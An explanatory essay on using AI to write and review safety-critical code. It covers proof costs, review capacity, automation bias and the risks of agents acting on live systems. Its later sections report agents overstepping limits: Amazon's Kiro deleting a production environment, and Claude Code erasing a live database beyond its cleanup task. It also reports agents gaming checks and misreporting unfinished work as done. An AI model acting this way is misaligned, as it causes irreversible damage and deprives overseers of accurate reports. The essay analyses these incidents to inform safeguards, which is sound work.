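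Proof doesn't replace all testing. The team still has to run the software on the target computer, since a proof about source code can't reveal a wiring fault or a slow sensor. The team must also show that the compiled program keeps the properties proved about the source. The scheme doesn't require a person to have written the proof, so an AI-written one could presumably receive the same credit.

Authorities permit formal proof but rarely require it. A panel description in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) outlines a deadlock in which companies won't invest in the tools without a market, the market won't grow without a mandate, and authorities won't mandate tools that are still immature.

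### What proof costs

The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, according to Heiser, and was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C. Kleppmann gives 20 person-years, which probably includes the reusable groundwork that Heiser leaves out. By these figures, each line of C needed more than 20 lines of proof and a quarter to half of a working day. Heiser notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as large takes about four times the work.

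Recent AI-written proofs cost far less per line. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 turned a human-written mathematical proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139, or about 7 cents a line. At that rate, 200,000 lines would cost about $14,000.

That figure is almost certainly too low for seL4. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies another agent's average cost of $12.60 per problem by the 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals in seL4's history and gets $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Eleven person-years at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2.2 million, which is not much more. The comparison is biased against the AI because the larger count includes years of later additions. Still, nobody has run the experiment, and estimates ranging from $14,000 to $1.8 million show how little is known about the cost at this scale.

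Neither figure includes human time. In the Isabelle project, people spent their reviews checking that the formal theorems matched the paper, because the proof checker had already verified the proofs.

### Whether cheap proof makes software safe

Kleppmann predicts that AI will soon make formal proof routine, and that people will read generated code as rarely as they now read a compiler's output. He expects the hard part to become writing the specification, which he considers progress because that is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

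The objection to relying on proof is that dangerous software often does what its requirements ask. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. The design allowed MCAS to act on a single sensor, so proving that the code matched the design would not have prevented either crash. On a smaller scale, a model could prove in seconds that code correctly implements the rule discarding every engine-speed reading below 800 rpm, and the engine still might not restart. Heiser explains that a better prover can't solve this because what people expect from a system is informal, so no one can prove that a specification captures all of it.

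Formal specification and proof do catch some bad requirements. An engineer who has to write "any one-hour period" as a formula must decide when the hour begins. She can also prove properties of the specification before any code exists, as the seL4 team did for confidentiality and integrity. A failed attempt to prove that the engine controller accepts true speed readings during a start would expose the 800 rpm mistake, but only if she thought to check that property.

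The objection therefore limits what proof can achieve, but doesn't make it less worthwhile. Kleppmann's case is strongest for components whose correct behaviour people can state briefly and agree on, such as range limits, message parsers and the separation of programs in memory. It is much weaker for software like MCAS, where the hard part is deciding what the aircraft should do when a sensor fails and the pilots are confused.

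Kleppmann's case also weakens if a model writes the specification. He regards the risk of losing something in translation as manageable, but a failure rate of 11% to 15% among verified programs would be unacceptable at Level A. If people stop reading the code, someone who understands the aircraft or the patient has to read the specification instead, and few such people have training in formal notation. Checking whether each postcondition rejects known wrong outputs takes much less training. An engineer who had never seen Dafny could ask whether the specification allows the elevator to sit at −10 degrees while the pilot commands 3.

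## Human review when code arrives faster than people can read it

Most safety-critical code still has no formal proof, so its approval depends heavily on people reading it. A reviewer on a certified project looks for faults, especially those that automatic checks miss. The infusion pump function that resets its count every clock hour passes its tests and triggers no static analyser warnings. A reviewer who knows what "any one-hour period" means for a patient is most likely to notice the problem. The reviewer also confirms traceability. A tool can check that a requirement is linked to a function, but someone has to read both to see whether the function does what the requirement specifies. The reviewer then signs the record, so the company and the authority know who judged the code acceptable.

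A reviewer with too much code to read can keep approving changes while reading less of each one. Requiring more sign-offs doesn't solve this. Amazon has reportedly started requiring senior engineers to sign off on some AI-assisted changes, which makes responsibility clearer but doesn't give anyone more time to read the code.

### How fast people can read and still find faults

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described the classic method of code inspection in 1976. A few colleagues study the code alone and then meet. One of them talks through it piece by piece, and a moderator records the faults and makes sure the programmer fixes them. The meetings covered about 100 to 150 lines an hour. Fagan reported that in one sample, inspections caught 82% of the errors found during development. That figure leaves out errors that nobody found, so the true share was probably lower.

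Later researchers studied reading speed directly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed data from a training programme in which programmers reviewed their own work. They concluded that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate, at which reviewers found more than half of the faults in the code. SmartBear, which sells review tools, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco in 2006 and found that people who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually reported fewer faults per line. Speed may not have caused all of that difference, because people also read quickly when the code is simple and has few faults.

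These rates are rough guides based on code that people wrote. AI-written code may take longer to review. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, point out that a reviewer can ask a colleague what the code was meant to do and learn over time where that colleague tends to make mistakes. A language model's explanation of its own code may be invented, and the model's strengths are uneven.

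### A capacity example

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has ten reviewers who each read 200 lines of code an hour for two hours a day. Together they can review 4,000 lines a day. The programmers write 3,000 lines a day, so the reviewers keep up. Then the company adopts AI tools and output rises to 6,000 lines a day, 2,000 more than the reviewers can read.

If the reviewers don't change how they work, the backlog grows by 2,000 lines a day. After twenty working days it reaches 40,000 lines, which would take the team ten days to clear even if no new code arrived. To prevent a backlog, the company could hire five more reviewers or have each one read for three hours a day. Otherwise the reviewers have to read 300 lines an hour, which is the easiest option because nobody has to approve it.

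When developers produce code faster, the number of faults that reviewers miss can grow faster than the amount of code. Suppose the code contains 10 faults per 1,000 lines and reviewers catch 60% of them. At 3,000 lines a day, they miss 12 of the 30 faults. At 6,000 lines a day there are 60 faults, and if reading faster cuts the detection rate to 50%, reviewers miss 30. Doubling the output has multiplied the missed faults by 2.5. To keep missed faults at 12 a day, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the faults, or the AI tools would have to produce half as many faults per line while reviewers still caught 60%.

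The company could also limit new code to the 4,000 lines its reviewers can read, which is still a third more than before and keeps every check in place. The limit would frustrate a team whose agents could write far more, but unread code can't go into a certified product anyway.

Splitting a 6,000-line change into small pieces lets a reviewer hold each piece in her head and compare it with one requirement, though she still has 6,000 lines to read. But a fault may depend on two pieces that look fine separately. If one change makes a sensor function return tenths of a degree and another uses the result as whole degrees, somebody has to read them together. Developers can reduce the amount of reading by asking the model for less code, for example by telling it to leave out checks for conditions that can't occur.

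### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a real company through a similar change. The company sells customer-support software, which is not safety-critical. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company put no limit on spending for the tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

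The company roughly doubled its output in the tenth month. On the researchers' main count, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

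How much of the doubling AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. He et al. compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

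The paper also describes its estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because few companies have such generous budgets and so much new code. In repositories from before 2022, output rose by only about 12% after AI adoption, an increase that could be due to chance. Makers of aircraft and medical devices often maintain much older code.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company's response shows in the kind of review each pull request received:

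| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load probably didn't read every change as closely as before, though some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

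AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than similar changes by the same author. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered, mainly because fewer changes received written human comments.

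A certified project has less freedom to replace human reviewers with AI. At Level A, an AI tool that replaces a human reviewer needs qualification, and without it the surplus code would stay in the queue. A manager who sees a long queue may then press the reviewers to work faster, and that pressure does not appear in any statistic.

Studies of other projects suggest that less review is common but not universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes that gap, so a few prolific users may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early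 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in a fixed set of active repositories. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments than human ones, although they merged faster on average. He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-authored changes after allowing for size. So reviewers don't approve all AI code without scrutiny. They may examine the changes they open quite closely and never open the rest.

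### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

Reverts fell slightly as a share of later pull requests, though they should have risen if less human review had let a larger share of faulty changes into the product. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%. Developers who submitted AI-authored changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

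That conclusion seems fair for faults developers notice quickly. If the AI tools had regularly broken the login page, someone would have reverted the changes within hours. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because more lenient reviewing also keeps it high.

A revert, however, requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. The pump's fault may first appear years after release, when a patient receives a double dose between minutes 58 and 61. Until then, it would not affect the revert rate. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

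The number of faults can also grow while the rate per change stays flat. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of reverts per developer was about 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, while the number of pull requests was 1.8 times as high. The share of changes reverted fell, but developers reverted more changes overall. Passengers and patients are exposed to the total number of faults in a product, so a lower rate per change doesn't protect them if the number of changes grows faster than the rate falls.

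For companies that can't review everything, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. Ranking changes by risk is a sensible way to decide. In the capacity example, 1,500 of the 6,000 daily lines might belong to functions that could kill someone. Reading those at 150 lines an hour takes 10 of the team's 20 hours, so the reviewers would have to read the other 4,500 at 450 an hour, which is close to skimming. The plan is acceptable only if those 4,500 lines are less dangerous and the standard allows a lighter check.

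For safety-critical projects, the hazard analysis is a better starting point for ranking changes than how often the code is edited, because it already identifies the functions whose failure would do the most harm. The developers who worked with Heander and colleagues proposed treating rarely changed lines as riskier, since a change to long-settled code is unusual. That is easy to calculate, but it could give a low rank to a function that controls a drug dose if engineers edit it every week.

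### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with less scrutiny than it needs. It tends to get stronger as a tool improves, because people see fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to spot. Suppose 1 in 200 changes has a serious fault. A reviewer who checks 100 changes a month has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of encountering no faulty changes in a given month. If she approves everything unread, she will be right 99.5% of the time, and she may not hear about the faults until much later.

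Overconfidence makes the review problem worse. In a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues at Stanford, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used a version of OpenAI's Codex that has long been out of use, so the result doesn't show how secure AI-written code is now. The mismatch between confidence and quality is still relevant, because a better model gives people more reason to be confident.

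For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers and then watched them use Gemini 2.5 Pro for tasks with security risks. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, even when they had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. They tended to think about security later, when they reviewed the result. They trusted boilerplate and security-critical code about equally, and their career stage when AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how well they did.

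With only 15 participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that AI caused this behaviour. If the pattern is common, though, reviewers have to catch problems that programmers used to prevent while writing, even as the amount of code grows. Some participants had found their own countermeasures, such as putting security requirements in prompt templates and asking the model what concerns remained. Certified projects can use such templates more reliably because their requirements are already written down and a tool can add them to every prompt.

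A company can measure its reviewers' attention by inserting known errors into copies of real code and mixing them in with the normal work. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by sometimes showing them X-ray images of weapons that are not in the bag. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If they find 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. A company therefore needs many planted errors to tell whether reviewers have become less attentive since it adopted AI.

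Planted faults also give reviewers a reason to keep looking, because they know some changes contain errors. The results are useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Reviewers might find every swapped plus and minus sign and still miss code that uses a clock hour where it should use a rolling hour. The company also needs a strict procedure to keep the altered copies out of the product. If managers use the scores to punish people, reviewers may learn to hunt for planted faults and neglect real ones.

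### Deciding where to look

Heander and colleagues, who worked with the toolmaker JetBrains, asked 17 practitioners what makes AI-written changes to several files hard to review. The participants grouped their answers and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes. An agent presents every part of its work with the same confidence, so the reviewer can't tell which parts need a closer look, and reading everything with equal care may be the only safe response. The researchers say reviewers lack trust calibration, the ability to match the effort they spend on each part of a change to its risk.

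With some of the same practitioners, the researchers designed a tool that moves from an overview of the change to individual files and then to "chunks", the smallest groups of edits that compile and pass the tests together. An AI "judge" marks each area red, yellow or green. The researchers then surveyed developers about the tool, discarding 54 of the 97 responses because language models appeared to have written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort and 52% expected it to make trust easier to assess. They had only watched an animated demonstration, and the researchers did not measure whether reviewers found more faults with the tool, so the answers mainly show that the respondents would like to try it.

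The judge is also a language model, so its marks can be wrong for the same reasons as the code. Heander and colleagues see it as a guide to where reviewers should look and leave the decision to them. The way someone describes a change can also sway an automated reviewer's verdict, according to research cited by Zinovyeva and colleagues. They give this as a reason for letting AUMOVIO's developers run the verify tool themselves.

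An AI reviewer can be valuable as a second reader if it finds faults that the person misses. Suppose a person finds 60% of the faults in a change and the AI finds 50%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If the AI finds only faults that the person would have found, the pair still misses 40%. The real figure is probably in between.

The benefit depends on the human reviewer reading as carefully as before. If she relaxes because the AI has already checked the change, she might catch only 40% of faults. If her misses are unrelated to the AI's, the pair would miss 30%, which is still fewer than she used to miss alone. But if she finds only faults that the AI has already reported, they miss 50%, and the team would have been safer without the AI reviewer.

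A simple precaution is to have the human reviewer record her own findings before she opens the AI's report. This removes most of the time saving, so on critical code the better reason to use an AI reviewer is to find more faults. On less critical code, letting the AI's marks direct her attention may be worth the risk, provided she also reads a random sample of the areas it marked green.

### Where the next reviewers will come from

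Reviewers have to recognise faults in code they didn't write. Engineers have traditionally learned to do this by writing code, breaking it and working out why it failed, but AI tools can now do much of that work for them.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study conducted through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI assistance affects learning. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. One group had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. The group with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster on average.

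Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns. In three of them, participants kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking only conceptual questions or by making sure they understood the code the AI generated. Average scores for those patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. Averages for the other three, which included handing over the whole task and asking the AI to fix each error, ranged from 24% to 39%. The AI group had only 26 people, so each pattern describes just a few participants. They also chose their own way of working, and the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

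Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant scored better because its members had to resolve errors themselves. The experiment tested understanding of one library shortly after a brief task, so it can't show what happens to an engineer over five years. Most participants had at least seven years of programming experience, which suggests that even experienced programmers have this problem when the material is new. The assistant was an old model in a chat window, and an agent that finishes the job alone would give people even less practice.

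*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who said AI helped them learn new skills and take on work that had been beyond them. These are self-reports, and people can believe they have learned something they couldn't explain. Still, the survey is compatible with the experiment, because an engineer may learn more by asking an AI tool why a timer fails than by guessing for an hour, but may learn nothing by asking it to fix the timer.

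At a company that makes safety-critical products, any loss of skill would appear late, because most current reviewers learned their trade before AI coding tools existed and can keep checking AI-written code for years. The shortage of skilled reviewers would come when they retire and their successors have approved thousands of changes but debugged few. Hiring wouldn't solve it quickly if other companies had trained their staff the same way.

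Companies can address this at little expense. They could have trainees write and debug some functions without AI, or require anyone who submits AI-written code to explain it to a colleague without help. Junior engineers could also sit in on reviews of critical code. These measures use up some of the time that AI saves, and the benefit comes years later, so a manager with a deadline has an obvious reason to put them off.

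### When AI writes or judges the safety argument

People also have to review the safety case, which for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Companies would naturally like help writing and checking a document that long.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a study from NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for evidence that language models can do this work and found 14 publications. These proposed using models to write parts of an argument, translate it into formal notation, and suggest "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. For the claim that an engine controller rejects only faulty speed readings, one defeater would be that true readings during a start are below 800 rpm and would be rejected too.

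Eight of the publications tested the models' performance, and Graydon and Lehman were not persuaded by any of the methods. Some researchers quizzed a model on the notation for safety arguments, but the answers are in online manuals, and someone can know the notation and still argue badly. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one test, on 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters. The examples in these tests were small academic cases that left out much of what a real project needs, and they were older than the models, which may have seen them in training.

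They concluded that nobody had shown that the tools work, and that using them might make systems less safe or fail to reduce costs. The models in those studies are now old, and current ones would probably score better on the same tests. But better scores would not resolve the objection, because the tests provide little evidence about a full safety case.

Graydon and Lehman's more lasting point is that a person still has to supervise the model's safety argument, which is a different task from writing one. Nobody has measured how well people do it, which weakens the claim, often made by supporters of AI tools, that automation should help because humans make mistakes. An engineer who writes the argument has to think through why the system is safe, and in the process she may notice that the evidence is thin. Automation would save her mostly typing, which was never the hard part, and receiving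 500 fluent pages would make the thinking both harder to do and easier to skip.

The two researchers therefore want experiments that compare how people perform with these tools and with cheaper help for human reviewers. If a language model is useful because it has learned common defeaters from published examples, a company could put those defeaters on a checklist for its engineers.

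## Letting agents act on live systems

A reviewer who finds a fault in code or a safety case can send it back before it harms anyone. But when a coding agent works on a system already in use, its mistake may take effect before anyone reads what it did.

### From suggesting a command to running it

Suppose a hospital has 400 infusion pumps that receive their dose limits over the network from a central server. Three pumps have stopped getting updates, and an engineer wants to know why. A coding assistant might suggest a command that clears the server's queue. She reads the command, perhaps asks a colleague, and decides whether to run it. This gives her a chance to catch a mistake before the command runs, though she may miss it.

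If she hands the job to an agent, the agent runs the commands itself, usually with the permissions of her account. It might read the logs, restart a service, delete what looks like an old file of dose limits, load another, and report that the three pumps are up to date. She may see only the report. If the deleted file was the current one, pumps all over the hospital could already be accepting doses they should reject.

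An agent also has more chances to make errors when it takes many steps between human checks. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The real figure could be higher, because an agent can notice a failed command and try again, or lower, because one wrong assumption about which file is current can spoil every later step.

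### What determines the damage

The damage from a wrong command depends mostly on what the agent is permitted to do, how much the command affects, how quickly someone notices, and whether anyone can undo the effect.

Permissions limit what the agent can change. If the engineer's account can only read logs, the agent can misdiagnose the problem but can't change any pumps. Reach is the number of devices or people a change affects. If all 400 pumps have the wrong limits for six hours, patients are exposed for 2,400 pump-hours, compared with 60 if the agent could change only ten pumps.

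Some errors take much longer to notice than others. Customers complain within minutes when a shop's website stops taking orders, but a wrong dose limit has no visible effect until a nurse mistypes a dose and the pump accepts it, which might not happen for weeks. Once someone notices, the engineer can quickly reload the right file, but that can't undo a dose a patient has already received.

### Amazon's cost tool, December 2025

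The best-known dispute over an agent's action concerns Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. It stopped working for some customers in mid-December 2025, and Amazon and its employees give different explanations for why.

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* gives the employees' version, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have to approve such a change, but the engineers had not required that. Employees also described an earlier disruption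 involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer, and a senior employee called the two outages small but entirely foreseeable.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The company called the interruption brief. It affected one service in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer had inquired about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

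Amazon and the employees disagree less about what caused the December incident than their argument suggests. In its published reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the employees also complained about permissions and a missing approval. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. But an experienced engineer would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a fault, so permissions that are tolerable for an engineer may be too broad for an agent.

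Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to blame the user, and the employees spoke anonymously. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures that outsiders could check. It later required peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use, so it evidently saw value in having a second person check.

### Amazon's website, March 2026

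In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 users reported problems (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026). The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

Amazon called engineers to a meeting about the outages. The briefing note, described in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, mentioned a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many other things. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors and acknowledged that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, added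 that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. According to press reports, the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting. Roytburg credits these reports to the Financial Times, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits them to CNBC.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that the meeting was a routine weekly review, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

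Outsiders can't tell which version of the approval rule is right. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. A rule like that would cover changes made with or without AI, so one possible reading is that Amazon tightened approvals and is still correct that it had no special rule for AI. Some engineers also told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents because of job cuts, which Amazon also disputes.

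If Amazon's account is accurate, in the March case an engineer acted on an AI tool's suggestion rather than delegating the action to the tool. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting how far an error could spread would have helped whether the bad advice came from an agent, a wiki or a colleague.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

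People can also blame AI for failures it had no part in. On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours after radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights and over 1.5 million affected passengers.

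Within hours of the ground stop, people suspected AI. Days earlier, the FAA had extended SMART, an AI tool that helps controllers manage air routes, to the whole country. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that day that his department was looking into a connection (Tangermann, *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, 2026). The tool's maker denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). A few days later, Mullin repeated on Fox News the opinion of "one guy in the tech industry" that AI was behind the recent outages (Tangermann, *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, 2026). The FAA also denied that SMART was involved, according to The Blaze's *You’ll never guess what caused the biggest FAA ground stop since 9/11* (2026).

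Officials traced the failure to a router. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports preliminary findings that FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. In October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install the router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He returned on 13 November and again had trouble, because the main fibre-optic line had a fault he didn't know about. He forced the installation through, and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line across the network.

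The companies still disagree about the details. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says it worked as the installer had configured it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). None of these explanations involves AI. The public case against SMART had been based almost entirely on its timing.

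The change's reach and the speed of detection mattered here as much as they would if an agent had made the change. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators his department had expected work at such a remote site to have little or no effect on the national airspace. A report by Cisco, which made the older routers, found that L3Harris prolonged the trouble by detecting it late, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. People with decades of experience on that network misjudged how far one change could spread, so it would be unwise to rely on an agent's estimate.

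### Records an investigator would need

The ground stop also led to a dispute over access to the logs. Duffy complained of L3Harris, "I can't get the logs because they own it." The company replied that FAA officials had been reviewing the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Whoever is right, a customer should secure access in the contract before anything fails, so that investigators can use the logs.

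To tell whether an AI tool contributed to a failure, investigators would need more than ordinary system logs:

- A separate account for each agent. If Kiro works under an engineer's name, the log may not distinguish its commands from hers.
- The model's version, its settings and instructions, and copies of the documents it read. Without the old wiki page, nobody could tell whether Amazon's engineer got bad advice because the model misread the page or because the page was wrong.
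- Every command with its time, its result and the permissions then in force.
- The name of the person who approved each risky step, and exactly what appeared on the screen at the time.
- For code, a note of which parts an AI tool wrote and what people changed afterwards.

The company should store these records where the agent can't edit them and keep them for as long as the product is in use. A dose fault may surface years after release, and by then the provider may have withdrawn the model, so no one could rerun it to see how it behaved.

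Even with perfect logs, a company can tell only that AI was involved in an outage. Suppose AI tools assist with 80% of a company's changes and appear in 16 of its 20 outages. That is the share one would expect if AI made no difference. Amazon reportedly wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so AI would appear in the history of many of its failures even if it didn't raise the risk. To learn whether it does, a company has to count the changes that went well too, and compare changes of similar difficulty made with and without AI.

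### Agents that overstep, and work that isn't finished

Agents sometimes do more than their users intended. Nolan reports that in 2026 an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website when the automation erased the live site's network, its services and a database with years of course data. It was only supposed to clean up duplicates, but because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, it misidentified what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for removing safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish.

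His setup error contributed, as the misconfigured role did at Amazon. Such errors will often contribute, because an agent acts on the information about the system that it gets from people and documents. A human contractor might have asked why the supposed duplicates contained years of records.

Agents can also present work as done when it isn't. The closest 2026 evidence in this field is about code that passes a check without doing the job, like the fixes that silenced a static analyser by removing behaviour the task needed. Nolan cites a METR study, which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding test. On a live system, an engineer who reads "all pumps updated" should therefore check the pumps directly, or query them with a separate tool, before closing the job.

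These cases don't show how often agents overstep or misreport, because people write about a deleted database but not about the uneventful jobs before it. On a system that can kill someone, the possibility of either is enough reason to limit what an agent can do.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The agent at the hospital could have read-only access to the server, with a person making any changes. This is the most dependable safeguard because it works even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. An instruction such as "do not delete anything" is weaker because the agent can still delete things.

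Someone has to define these narrow roles and keep them up to date, and an agent that lacks a permission will stop halfway through a job. The quick fix is to grant it broad access, which people may then forget to revoke. On a certified project, the permissions should protect the evidence as well as the product. If an agent can change the flight control code and overwrite the stored test results, reviewers can't be sure that the results came from testing that code.

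Two-person approval requires a second engineer to approve a risky command before it runs. The person who started the agent can't be the approver because she isn't independent: the agent is working on her behalf. The approver also needs to see the actual command, since a summary such as "clean up old files" could describe either a harmless deletion or the deletion of every dose limit in a hospital.

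Approval takes time, and people get careless when they do too much of it. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each needs three minutes of real attention, the approver has ten hours of work a day. She'll soon start approving requests without checking them properly. Nolan reports that some coders already let Claude Code act without asking, partly to save time. If the company requires approval only for commands that delete data, release software or change permissions, there might be ten requests a day, which would take half an hour.

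An agent can try things on a copy of the system in a separate test environment. It shouldn't hold any password or key that works on the live system, so that confusing the copy with the live system, as happened to Grigorev, does no harm. Copies cost money, especially if they include aircraft hardware, and they are never quite the same as the original. L3Harris said its equipment had gone through years of testing, and technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble, but a fibre line in Arkansas was faulty.

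Staged release sends a change to a few devices before the rest. Suppose the hospital updates 20 of its 400 pumps and watches them for 48 hours, a total of 960 pump-hours. If the update has a fault that shows up once in 100 pump-hours, staff will almost certainly see it before the other 380 pumps are updated. If the fault shows up once in 10,000 pump-hours, they have only about a 9% chance of seeing it. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance would take 30,000 pump-hours, or about two months with 20 pumps. Waiting is also dangerous if the update corrects a serious fault, because the other 380 pumps keep that fault in the meantime.

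### Why rollback helps a website more than a pacemaker

Rollback means restoring the previous working version of the software. It is a large part of why web companies can release quickly. If a change breaks the checkout page, engineers restore the old page and customers return, though the company loses some sales. Rollback doesn't recover deleted data, so the company also needs backups that the agent has no permission to delete.

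A patient who depends on a pacemaker can lose consciousness within seconds if it stops pacing, so restoring the old program an hour later won't help. Getting the program to the device can also be slow. When Abbott issued a security update for its pacemakers in 2017, patients had to visit a clinic to have it installed. During the installation, each device ran for about three minutes in a backup mode that engineers had built in beforehand to protect patients.

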